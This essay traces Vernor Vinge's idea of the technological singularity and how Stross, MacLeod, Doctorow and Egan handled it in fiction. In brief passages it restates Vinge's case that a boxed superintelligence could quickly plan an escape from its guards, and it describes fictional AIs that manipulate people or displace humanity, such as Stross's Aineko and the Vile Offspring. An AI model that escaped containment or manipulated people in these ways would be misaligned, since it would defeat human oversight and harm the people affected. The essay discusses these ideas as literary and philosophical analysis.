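# Vernor Vinge's singularity in the fiction of Charles Stross, Ken MacLeod, Cory Doctorow and Greg Egan

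## Vinge's singularity and the problem it set for novelists

The technological singularity is the point at which superintelligences appear and earlier models of the future stop working. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the 1980s and gave it its best-known form in a 1993 essay. Charles Stross and Ken MacLeod in Scotland, the Canadian Cory Doctorow and the Australian Greg Egan took it up in their own novels. Not all of them believed in it, but it mattered to their work because if nobody can understand a superintelligence, it is hard to see how anybody could write a novel about one.

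Vinge, born in Wisconsin in 1944, taught at San Diego State University until 2000, then wrote full-time but published almost nothing after 2011. He died in March 2024. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* credits him with Hugo Awards, the field's best-known prize, for three novels and two novellas. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In a 2012 interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that he was drawing a comparison with a black hole, from which an outside observer can get only a few kinds of information.

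### The argument of 1993

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend mostly on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty, and he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

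Vinge expects a runaway to follow, because inventing things is intellectual work and smarter beings will do it faster. One thing they can invent is a still smarter being, which will arrive after a shorter wait. The statistician I. J. Good had made this argument in the 1960s under the name "intelligence explosion", and Vinge quotes him. Vinge supports it with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials much faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans outpace other animals.

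This is the weakest step in the argument, because an analogy can't show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If designers make the easy improvements first, a smarter designer may face a harder job. Vinge did describe one way the singularity could fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

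Vinge thought, though, that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also rejected the proposal to lock the machine up and use its answers. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it could spend two years planning an escape in about one minute of their time. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, since safe rules would make it less able than its unrestricted competitors.

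Vinge wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was "one possibility" after the singularity, and perhaps not the scariest, since minds of roughly human ability might survive as components inside larger ones. He didn't present either as the expected outcome. Years later, he told Richard Marshall of the magazine 3:AM that the singularity would probably be very good for humanity, and named nuclear war as the kind of threat to avoid.

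### Why fast change is not enough

Vinge was explicit that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, though people often use the word for any period of dizzying technical change. In the Lightspeed interview, he said that Mark Twain, brought to the twenty-first century by time machine, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Very fast progress by human beings leaves everyone in Twain's position, whereas the singularity would leave unaided humans in the goldfish's. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge described the world afterwards as "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

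The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word, uses it differently from Vinge. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, quotes Kurzweil's 2005 definition, in which human intelligence expands "by a factor of trillions" by merging with machines, and a later forecast that this will happen in 2045. Both men expect superhuman minds, but they disagree about how far ahead anyone can predict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. In the first, Accelerating Change, technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that allow prediction. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong assigns that school to Kurzweil, the "event horizon" school to Vinge and the "intelligence explosion" school to Good.

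The mathematical meaning of "singularity" supports Vinge's choice of word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful values. An exponential curve has no such point, because it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period and has a finite value on every date. Still, the contrast is less sharp than the division into three schools suggests, since Vinge himself called the runaway "exponential" and based his forecast date on the same smooth hardware trend that Kurzweil extrapolates.

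Vinge's definition also doesn't require the change to be sudden. Writers on AI call the passage from human-level to superhuman AI the takeoff. A hard takeoff takes hours or days, while a slow one, which Vinge calls "soft", takes years or decades. Vinge's lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), list Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff. He told Marshall that most of the routes could lead to either kind, perhaps depending on whether an arms race was under way.

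Vinge told Lightspeed about a friend in robotics who accepted everything about the singularity except its unintelligibility. The friend said the new world would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence rose along with it, and he intended to be one of those people. Vinge granted the point. "Unknowable" therefore means unknowable to people whose intelligence stays as it is, which matters a good deal for fiction because novels are read by such people.

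### The wall

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had hit the problem before anyone else. Authors of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, extrapolate from present technology for a living. They used to be able to put the incomprehensible millions of years ahead. Now, he wrote in 1993, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it stood close by. Interstellar empires, and even interplanetary ones, seemed to belong to a time after the human era. He told Blaschke that this was sad, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human". (A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans that has changed too much to count as one.)

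Vinge had met the difficulty much earlier, as a beginner. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose mind is linked to a computer. According to Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), Vinge proposed a sequel in which a human being gets the same boost, and the editor John W. Campbell turned it down on the grounds that no one can write such a character. The blog calls this silly, given that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison only partly works. An author can describe a rocket without being able to build one, and can likewise report that a superhuman character solved a problem, but can't put the character's reasoning on the page without having done it.

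Stross agreed that the near future had become very hard to write about, but he doubted that the singularity was the only reason. In Jon Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a public discussion on the online forum the WELL, he argued that even someone who thinks AI impossible would get stuck trying to look twenty years ahead, because culture has split into too many kinds and something major always goes unnoticed. Science fiction in the 1970s, for example, almost entirely missed the personal computer.

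Vinge's 1993 essay does make some claims about the world beyond the singularity, describing minds that communicate far faster than speech and selves that can be copied, merged or resized. Vinge seems to have believed that one can list features of that world without being able to imagine living in it, and a novelist needs to imagine living in it more than to list its features.

### Four ways round it

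The simplest solution is to skip the singularity itself. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), some people who were sealed in stasis fields, where no time passes, come out to find the rest of humanity gone and have a murder to solve. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* notes that the book only implies what happened in the meantime, so the reader knows no more than the people left behind.

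Vinge's next device was to change the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy has four concentric zones. At the core, in the Unthinking Depths, even human-level intelligence cannot exist. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light. Farther out, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light, but by Vinge's account superhuman minds are possible only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Vinge called this a "magical assumption" and said he made it to try to get round the limits that the singularity puts on writers. It let him combine several kinds of science fiction in one universe and write about characters with human-level minds whose actions could matter. The novel still has a superintelligence, an ancient AI that wakes and absorbs whole civilisations, but the plot follows the people looking for a weapon against it.

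Stross set the singularity well before the opening of *Singularity Sky* (2003), by which time an AI called the Eschaton has emerged and humans are scattered across space. On the WELL he described the Eschaton as a "tap-dance" around the "Vingean singularity", which he called a perilous crack in the road for anyone writing space opera. The Eschaton also keeps faster-than-light travel from violating causality. Stross admitted that none of this was very plausible.

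The last method is to take the reader through the singularity with characters who stay nearly human. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a family story that runs through most of the twenty-first century, is the standard example. Its characters practise uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer to run as software, but they stay human enough for a reader to follow. Vinge told Lightspeed that it was probably the "most courageous walkthrough" of the singularity in fiction. He added that by the time the story reached the 2070s, Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what such a world would be like.

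Novelists can also stop the story before takeoff, as David Marusek does in *Counting Heads* (2005). Vinge mentioned to Blaschke that they could instead imagine a disaster big enough to set technology back to a level an author can describe.

### How the idea travelled

Locus, in its obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credits the 1993 paper with a great influence on later science fiction. That is probably right, but the novelists' own statements are better evidence of what each of them took from Vinge. In his remark about the Eschaton, Stross explicitly names Vinge's idea, says that it stood in his way, and identifies the part of the novel that he built to deal with it. In Ted Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), another WELL discussion, Doctorow named "the Vingean Singularity" first among the ideas that he and Stross were answering in their joint novel *The Rapture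 of the Nerds* (2012).

In that discussion Stross also said that he got many of the ideas for *Accelerando* from the email list of the Extropians, a 1990s movement, organised around the list, that hoped to overcome death and human limits through technology. He said he had been on the list, or an early successor, from some time in early 1991, and first ran into MacLeod there. He was recalling events from some twenty years earlier and was a little vague about which list it was. But in 2003 he had already described meeting MacLeod there, and had called himself a fellow-traveller of the Extropians who didn't "buy the complete package".

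The list's archive supports his account for the later years. In a January 2001 thread about "the Singularity idea", Stross (2001) told a reader of MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* not to judge it in isolation, because it was the third of four connected books and the last changed the meaning of the rest. A year later Hal Finney (2002), in *Toast, by Charlie Stross*, recommended the new story collection by "list member Charlie Stross" and quoted from a story Stross had written with Doctorow. So these people were reading and discussing one another's fiction, but the posts don't show what, if anything, MacLeod learned from Vinge.

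Stross also picked up many ideas there that were not Vinge's. The Matrioshka brain in *Accelerando*, named after the Russian dolls, is a set of nested shells of computers around a star. As Stross explained on the WELL, engineers dismantle most of the planets and turn the material into small free-flying computers, so many that they hide the star. The innermost run on sunlight, and each layer farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Stross credited the design mostly to Robert Bradbury, who developed it in the mid to late 1990s from an earlier speculation, the "Jupiter brain", that the Extropians had enjoyed discussing. The novel measures progress by the solar system's computing power per kilogram of matter, an idea Stross took from a book by Kurzweil.

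The roboticist Hans Moravec was another source. A post of early 2001 in the thread *The non-existence of posthumans* refers readers to Moravec's paper on the computing power of the brain, and calls him over-optimistic. Vinge's 1993 essay also cites Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) for the hardware trend on which its forecast depends. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from that book, calls learning a faster kind of evolution, which is close to the analogy that Vinge used four years later for the runaway. A novelist could have taken the idea from either man, which makes influence hard to trace.

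The idea could also have come from neither. Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the problem independently. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* quotes the novelist John Scalzi as saying that the idea had become so common by the time of Vinge's death that it no longer felt as if anyone had invented it. The evidence for Stross and Doctorow is testimony that names Vinge, and for MacLeod it is his place on the same list. Stross's recollection of the list doesn't put Egan there, and the uploaded minds in Egan's novels aren't evidence of a debt to Vinge, because several other people were also writing about minds as software.

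## Can humans understand a superhuman mind? Stross and Egan disagree

Stross and Egan have both written novels full of minds that run as software, but they disagree about whether people could understand the cleverest ones. In Stross's *Accelerando*, posthuman minds end up as far above humanity as humanity is above tapeworms. Egan suspects that humans could follow any being's reasoning, given enough time and paper. If he is right, Vinge went too far in calling the world after the singularity unknowable, though it might still be very hard to know.

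### The Macx family and the companies

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows three generations of one family through nine linked stories, in three parts called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". The book's publication history dates the first story, "Lobsters", to the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's*. Stross says he wrote the stories between 1998 and 2003, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*.

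Manfred Macx, the hero of the early stories, invents things and gives the patents away. In "Lobsters" he gets a phone call from spiny lobsters whose nervous systems a laboratory has uploaded one neuron at a time. They want to get away from humans before the singularity, and he finds them work running an automated factory in space. His daughter Amber grows up in orbit around Jupiter. A software copy of her travels in a starship the size of a drinks can to an alien communications device three light years away. Her son Sirhan lives on Saturn among refugees from the inner solar system. The family also has a robot cat, Aineko, which almost everyone underestimates.

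The trouble starts with company law. A company is largely a set of rules about who decides what, and a programmer can write such rules as software. By the second story Manfred has more than 16,000 companies run by software. Each has three directors, all of them other companies, and is a director of three more. Each runs a script that determines what it does and which instructions it passes on. A lawyer who rings about one of them learns that its president, secretary and chair are companies too, and that Manfred, who has never heard of it, is only a technical contractor. Then somebody automates the opposing side's lawsuits, which start arriving every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day. Manfred works out that a week of this would saturate every court in the United States.

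Only the speed is superhuman in this episode. The same is true of a news item in the first story, in which the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that a tax demand always reaches a company that no longer exists.

Over the following decades companies become self-aware and start to displace people. By the eighth decade of the century, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism obsolete. It is more efficient than any human market, so the societies that use it are richer. The refugees on Saturn get free food and housing but live in a backwater by comparison. Manfred's companies were already allocating resources as a central planner would, so he may have built an early version of the system that displaces his grandchildren. Apparently because of this history, the refugees' guide for new arrivals lists forming a limited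 liability company as a crime, with a cross-reference to the singularity.

Joining Economics 2.0 takes what the guide calls "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, quotes Sirhan's explanation. Uploading isn't enough, because uploaded people can copy themselves to get more done but are still human and can't work well outside human limits. The extensions that allow full participation replace a person's continuous consciousness with a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. Sirhan compares the change to retraining as a seagull, since the result is very efficient but no longer a conscious human being.

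Vinge's friend in robotics meant to understand the singularity by growing more intelligent along with it. On Sirhan's account, he could gain the intelligence but would not survive the change. Humans fare no better among the aliens whom Amber's copy meets. Stross writes that they have stored her as a kind of currency against trades in "human species futures".

### Turning planets into computers

In the second story, Stross describes the singularity as "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless", which is close to Vinge's idea of it. He also says the critical point comes when the solar system averages one MIPS (a million instructions a second) for every gram of the planets' combined mass, which is 2×10²⁷ kilograms.

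*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* reprints the later bulletins, which give either a total or an average per gram. The missing figure can be calculated from the mass of the planets.

| Stage of the story | Total MIPS | MIPS per gram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth decade, human brains | 10²⁸ | 0.005 |
| Fourth decade, processors | 10³³ | 500 |
| Fifth decade, whole solar system | 2×10³³ | 1,000 |
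| Later, with the innermost planets in pieces | 10⁴² | 500 billion |

Stross isn't strict about these numbers. In the fourth decade he also makes the processors ten thousand times as powerful as all human brains together, which would come to 10³² MIPS in total, or only 50 MIPS per gram.

The step from 500 to 1,000 looks far too small. The number of processors was doubling every twenty million seconds, or a little under eight months. At that rate the total would double nearly sixteen times in ten years, growing by a factor of more than 50,000, but Stross has it double only once. He explains that the builders have run out of loose material. More than 99 per cent of the matter lies deep inside the planets, where nobody can use it without taking the planets apart.

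So they dismantle the planets, beginning with Mercury, which becomes a cloud of solar-powered computers, the start of a Matrioshka brain. Superconducting loops spin up Venus to prepare it for dismantling, and Mars, the Moon and the asteroids follow. Jupiter will take far longer, because lifting that much mass into orbit would require at least centuries, even with the sun's entire output. With barely a thousandth of the planetary mass converted, the shells already reach 10⁴² MIPS. Stross says this would support a billion civilisations like the one that existed just before the disassembly, which is close to the half a billion his own figures give.

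In Vinge's runaway, each mind designs a cleverer one. Growth in *Accelerando* depends much more on raw material and stalls when the material is hard to get at. Stross describes computing power per kilogram as following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. His characters can't agree on when the singularity happened or whether it happened at all.

### What the Vile Offspring want

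The refugees call the posthuman minds in the shells the Vile Offspring. The Offspring intend to break up Earth to fill a gap in their computers. They also reconstruct dead people from historical records, run them as software and send them to Saturn, where they arrive confused and without money. Nobody knows why, though the guide for new arrivals lists historical research, entertainment, revenge and "economic forgery" as possible reasons. Stross describes the Offspring from outside, by what they do to planets and people. This avoids Campbell's objection to superhuman characters, because Stross never has to supply their reasoning.

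The bulletins give two different explanations for why humans can't understand the Offspring. In one passage, the obstacle is the kind of mind. A tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human about a hundred billion, and the Offspring are as far beyond humans as a great logician is beyond a worm. In another, the obstacle is bandwidth. People outside the shells can exchange data with the inside, but too much computation happens there for any observer to keep up. Unlimited time would let an observer overcome the second obstacle but not the first.

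In his comment on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, Stross says that the narrator is Aineko, an AI that has found people easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. He adds that Aineko is not benevolent, and that the human survivors in the last chapter are simulations it is running. If so, Aineko is the one calling the reader "little tapeworm", and the comparison is poor evidence of what Stross himself thinks. In the comment, he instead stresses that the posthumans outcompete humanity and leave it mostly extinct.

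### Egan's argument

Egan was born in Perth in 1961. He has a degree in mathematics, and he told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that he had worked as a programmer, mostly in medical research, before he began writing full-time in 1992. He gave his fullest statement on superhuman minds in a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis*. Blackford asked about the way science keeps demoting humanity, first from the centre of the universe and then from the summit of creation. Egan replied that the demotions must stop somewhere. His argument runs roughly as follows.

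1. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A human being with something to write on is a computer of this general kind.
3. Minds are natural processes that a computer could run, and understanding something is part of what they do.
4. So no thought is closed to human beings in principle.

Egan states the first premise outright, and computer scientists call the property it describes Turing completeness. His example is that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, if he were willing to swap floppy disks all day. He makes one exception, for responding to outside events in real time.

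He words the second premise a little differently, saying that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. Faced with aliens from a billion-year-old culture, people would need only patience and "a very large notebook". The premise is certainly true in the literal sense. Alan Turing modelled his theoretical machine of 1936 on a clerk working through instructions with pencil and paper.

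Egan's remark to Blackford that the mind must arise from material processes, like everything else, supports the third premise. He had also told Carlos Pavón in 1998 that computers with the tools, flexibility and education of human beings would be as conscious as humans are. But he only "suspects" that what holds for computers and calculations also holds for minds and what they can understand, so he is presenting the conclusion as a conjecture.

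He is right to be cautious, because carrying out a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that someone could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese by hand without learning any Chinese. Searle was arguing about whether computers understand anything, but his example also applies to Egan's notebook, since a clerk might write out every step of an alien's thought without knowing what it was about.

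Egan could reply that understanding also breaks down into small steps. He told Blackford that advanced science mostly consists of fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus. His description is a good fit for the science people have mastered, but any science they couldn't break down this way would never have got into a textbook.

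One invention in *Accelerando* would defeat Egan's argument at its first step. Researchers in the fifth decade build a "Turing Oracle", a device that can tell whether any given calculation will ever finish. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this in every case, however much time and memory it has. A mind with an oracle could therefore reach results that a person with a notebook could never reproduce. Stross's researchers make theirs out of quantum entanglement, but nothing in known physics suggests that this is possible. Quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't eventually compute. Stross therefore has to add new physics to create a mind to which Egan's argument clearly doesn't apply.

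### Nine centuries as software

Egan's novels fit his theory. In *Permutation City* (1994), people are only beginning to make software copies of themselves, and the copies find the experience traumatic. *Diaspora* (1997) opens about a thousand years from now, when a civilisation has lived as software for nine centuries. Its citizens find this ordinary and think having a body is strange and limiting. An astrophysical event then devastates the humans who still have biological bodies, and the survivors set out to understand it better and find somewhere safe to live.

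Stross's fiction goes from uploaded lobsters to incomprehensible minds in well under a century. After nine hundred years, Egan's software people are worrying about a physics problem that they can explain to the reader. Egan does expect them to change a great deal, and he told Pavón that nobody who could reshape themselves at will would spend century after century imitating us. But he told David Conyers in 2009 that he dislikes the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become incomprehensible.

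None of this counts as evidence for the theory, because Egan has another reason for writing such characters. He told Blackford that he is "relatively conservative" about how minds will change. He said that present-day readers might struggle to relate to future people's experience, but that there wasn't much point in writing a novel on that premise. Egan thus deals with Vinge's problem by assuming that it won't arise.

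### A dog's mind at high speed

A thought experiment in Vinge's 1993 essay seems to count against Egan. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Most people will say no. He used the case to distinguish "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in nature.

Egan doesn't discuss the dog in these interviews, but his threshold suggests a reply. Dogs haven't mastered abstract reasoning, and running them faster won't change that, though Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. The experiment shows that there is a threshold between dogs and people, but Vinge's strong superhumanity requires another somewhere above people, and the dog is no evidence of that. The tapeworm example has the same weakness. Still, a dog can't notice what it is missing, and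 people may be no better placed to notice what they lack. Egan at least has a reason for thinking there is only one threshold, even if it applies more clearly to calculation than to understanding.

Speed alone would still make an enormous difference. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a century in about 53 minutes. A question that took ten seconds to ask would seem to it to last nearly four months. Retracing one hour of its thinking at human speed would take 114 years.

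The figures in *Accelerando* are worse. The shells run at 10⁴² MIPS and all the human brains of the fourth decade together at 10²⁸, a ratio of a hundred trillion to one. The whole human race, working on nothing else, would need about three million years to work through one second of the shells' computation.

People wouldn't have to work everything out again for themselves. A student can learn in an afternoon a theorem that took somebody a decade to find, and Egan imagines his aliens telling people things. But this requires the superior mind to be honest and willing to explain itself, and a short explanation to exist. The Vile Offspring explain nothing. The explanation also has to arrive in time to be useful, and Egan's exception for real-time events is a very large one. A tax inspector could in principle understand every transaction of the companies in "Lobsters", but the companies would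 no longer exist by the time he sent his demands.

Egan makes the stronger argument about what humans could ever understand, though he hasn't proved his case. But that is little comfort to anyone who has to make a decision while the fast minds are at work. Stross's refugees can see that Earth is next without a theory of the Vile Offspring's minds, and they spend their time arguing about how far to flee.

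### Did Egan get any of this from Vinge?

Egan mentions Vinge to Blackford only as one of the writers who have made "very enjoyable SF" out of AIs that rewrite themselves to become cleverer. Egan thinks people have no good reason to expect this in reality. His comment shows that he knew Vinge's fiction by 2009.

In interviews, Egan names influences other than Vinge. He told Blackford that as a teenager he found stories about minds as material things in Philip K. Dick and Stanisław Lem, and that he wrote a bad story about virtual reality when he was about thirteen, years before Vinge first spoke of a singularity. He wrote "Dust", which he later expanded into *Permutation City*, because he was bored with the way cyberpunk writers of the 1980s were wasting the subject. "Dust" appeared in 1992, the year before Vinge's essay.

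Egan may have read some early Vinge, since he told Conyers that he must have read all the major science fiction in print in English in the 1970s. He also told Conyers that he had almost given up on the genre when Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a novel about intelligent cells, revived his interest. Vinge's 1993 essay cites the short story that Bear expanded into that novel, so some of what Egan and Vinge have in common may come from Bear.

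## The "Rapture for nerds": MacLeod's joke and the novel named after it

People don't need to understand a superintelligence to hope that it will abolish death. MacLeod mocked that hope in *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Doctorow and Stross later adapted the phrase for the title of a novel, and people usually quote the phrase as MacLeod's own verdict. But in *The Cassini Division*, the character who says it is planning to wipe out a civilisation, and the people she mocks turn out to be right.

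### Ellen Ngwethu and the fast folk

The speaker is the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, and her targets are the Outwarders, who left ordinary humanity behind and turned themselves into software. According to the Kara.Reviews review of *The Cassini Division*, they also copied other people's minds by force and made the copies work on a wormhole near Jupiter, before lapsing into a kind of senility. *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a newsgroup post by Sullivan (2005), adds that they went mad and fell into Jupiter. Ellen, who is a few centuries old, is a senior member of the Cassini Division, the force that watches over them. Their descendants, the "fast folk", are now awake and sane.

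Ellen's side is the Solar Union, a socialist utopia of thirty billion people. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (1999) said he enjoyed the book enormously and had no idea whether its heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

Japanese and Korean bonded labourers worked out the Union's philosophy, the "true knowledge", in a camp whose library held only old copies of Marx, Nietzsche, Darwin and a few others. Shalizi (2015), in *Some Paths to the True Knowledge*, quotes its main claims that life is aggression, that might makes right, that nothing matters except what matters to you, and that people whose interests coincide should work together, against everyone else if necessary. Henry Farrell, in the Washington Monthly, explains that this could lead to socialism because people can free themselves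 only by recognising their selfish interests. In a separate note on *The Cassini Division* in The Bactra Review, Shalizi doubts that MacLeod believes any of it.

### The case for striking first

Ellen wants to destroy the fast folk before they grow stronger. She argues that "good" means good for us, and that "us" does not include the fast folk. She also believes that software minds are not conscious, and that wiping them out would therefore kill nobody.

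The first claim makes the second unnecessary, because if only human interests count, it doesn't matter whether the fast folk are conscious. Ellen partly recognizes this, since at one point she reflects with delight that humanity is evil from any non-human point of view. Sullivan notes that the fast folk do turn out to be conscious, but Ellen's position doesn't depend on the claim that they aren't.

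Another character, Mary-Lou Radiation Nation Smith, attacks the first claim using the true knowledge itself. She asks who "us" is, and argues that humans and posthumans are all machines with minds in a mindless universe, and that any who can work together make up an "us". Shalizi thinks Ellen has "very much the worse" of this exchange, and his reasons come from evolutionary game theory, which studies when selfish creatures cooperate.

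His example is a pair of bandits, Alice and Babur. If they rob together, each takes $1,000. If one betrays the other, the traitor takes $2,000 and the victim loses $500. If both turn traitor, they get nothing. In a single robbery, betrayal pays better whatever the partner does. But if they may rob together again, and each refuses to cooperate once betrayed, a traitor gets $2,000 once and nothing afterwards, while loyal partners get $1,000 each time. Loyalty then pays better if they would rob together more than twice on average.

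This helps Mary-Lou only if there is going to be another round. Shalizi adds that Ellen loses the argument unless she can destroy the fast folk, in which case no power remains to join or fear. Ellen destroys them with a swarm of comets. The true knowledge gives its followers no grounds to object to a first strike that works, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

Ellen also has a stronger point about waiting. On Shalizi's account, cooperation lasts only while each side can hurt the other if betrayed. Once the fast folk outgrow humans, they will have nothing to fear from them, however friendly they are now. In a passage Shalizi quotes, MacLeod suggests that posthumans could still value humans, as parents value their infants. Infants can't hurt their parents, but natural selection made parents care about them. One of Shalizi's readers objected that people who can rewire their brains can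 also change whom they care about, and the objection applies even more clearly to minds made of software.

A first strike is also risky. Peter Tillman replied to Sullivan, wondering why posthumans hostile to humans would leave themselves open to such a crude attack. Sullivan suggested they might have been short of resources, but also asked whether anyone who had survived the comets would announce it.

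### What Ellen can't deny

As Sullivan points out, the nerds in the book "had their Rapture". Ellen can laugh at the Outwarders for wanting to become more than human, but she can't call that ambition a fantasy, because her job is to guard against the result.

She also has a creed of her own, the true knowledge. It struck her, she says, "with the force of a revelation", and its founders built it from a handful of old books that they treated, ironically, as the last word in modern thought. If resembling a religion were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the true knowledge as much as the singularity. MacLeod probably knew this, since he comes from the Trotskyist tradition and critics have long called Marxism a religion.

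MacLeod returned to the subject in *Newton's Wake* (2004), in which ordinary humans survive another Rapture and keep backups of their minds. The characters call the catastrophe the Hard Rapture, so the insult has become the ordinary name of a historical event. MacLeod's earlier version was more modest. Sullivan notes that in *The Sky Road* (1999), "post-Singularity" refers to a near future with immortality pills and minds only slightly better than human.

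### Where the phrase came from

Most people credit the phrase to the novel. Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008) quotes a Guardian interview in which Stross did so. But in the online discussion that Newcomb hosted in 2012, Stross wrote that MacLeod "says he acquired" the phrase elsewhere. He promised to ask again, but warned that they usually met in a pub and that he might not remember the answer. His account is second-hand and vague, though he had no obvious reason to take credit away from a friend.

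The Extropians are an obvious possible source of the joke, since Stross and MacLeod met on their email list. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, reported that the Extropians jokingly called the coming changes "the technorapture". But that article appeared a year after the novel, so it can't show which joke came first, and the origin remains unsettled.

The wording also shifted from MacLeod's "for nerds" to "of the nerds", and IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* has "the rapture of the geeks". Stross used the phrase, and his advice on the singularity was "Forget it", in *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future.

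### What the likeness proves

First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* lists several similarities, including the end of death, a new age, and a world of peace and harmony. Stross, an atheist, said in Newcomb's discussion that he had slowly come to see belief in the singularity as "structurally isomorphic" with millenarian Christianity, except that it lacked Jesus. Millenarian Christians expect God to bring in a new order soon.

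IEEE Spectrum explains why people should be suspicious of this. Human beings have always wanted to escape death, so anyone who says they are about to may be following a wish rather than the evidence. A participant in Newcomb's discussion quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, as saying that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. Vinge would have been about 86 in 2030, the latest date he gave. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and has published a book on life extension. Doctorow discussed the book when he interviewed Kurzweil for *Asimov's*, and said it was meant to help baby-boomers live long enough to see the singularity. The Lifeboat Foundation has the interview online.

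In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, a writer recalls growing up among Christians whose pastors kept setting new dates for the Rapture, and carrying a book of such predictions everywhere, like "a secret gospel". This is only one person's story, but it is what the joke would lead us to expect.

None of this shows that the singularity won't happen. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone managed it, and the wish was no evidence against aeroplanes. The joke is a reason to give less weight to how many clever programmers believe in the singularity, and how enthusiastically, but it has no bearing on Good's argument that smart machines will design smarter ones.

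In a comment on a column by Doctorow, the writer Damien Broderick complained that Vinge had answered the joke in advance. In the afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the millennium should coincide with objective evidence for a singularity. Broderick insisted that the singularity is a metaphor taken from the upward curve of an exponential graph and "not a religious vision". But he admitted that everything beyond the curve is guesswork mixed with "desperate hope", and suggested that some of the dead whose heads had been frozen might be revived.

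Stross has a better argument against the singularity than its likeness to the Rapture. In his 2018 talk *dude you broke the future*, he says that the story of the AI singularity contains numerous places where "and then a miracle happens". He is objecting to missing steps, which would count against the singularity whether or not the idea resembled Christian belief. One of these places may be Vinge's claim that each smarter mind will produce the next one sooner.

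In the same talk Stross calls transhumanism, the movement to go beyond human limits through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He traces it to the Russian Cosmists, who hoped that science would one day raise the dead. Stross would need evidence that the Extropians got their hopes from the Cosmists, beyond the similarity between them, because people who hate death could easily come up with the same ideas independently.

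The comparison also fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity much better than Vinge's. Christians who expect the Rapture have a detailed account of what comes next, while Vinge said that people on this side couldn't know. Williams's article makes the same contrast, with futurists imagining "the end of life as we can know it". Vinge also didn't promise salvation, since he counted human extinction among the possibilities.

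### Doctorow's progressive apocalypse

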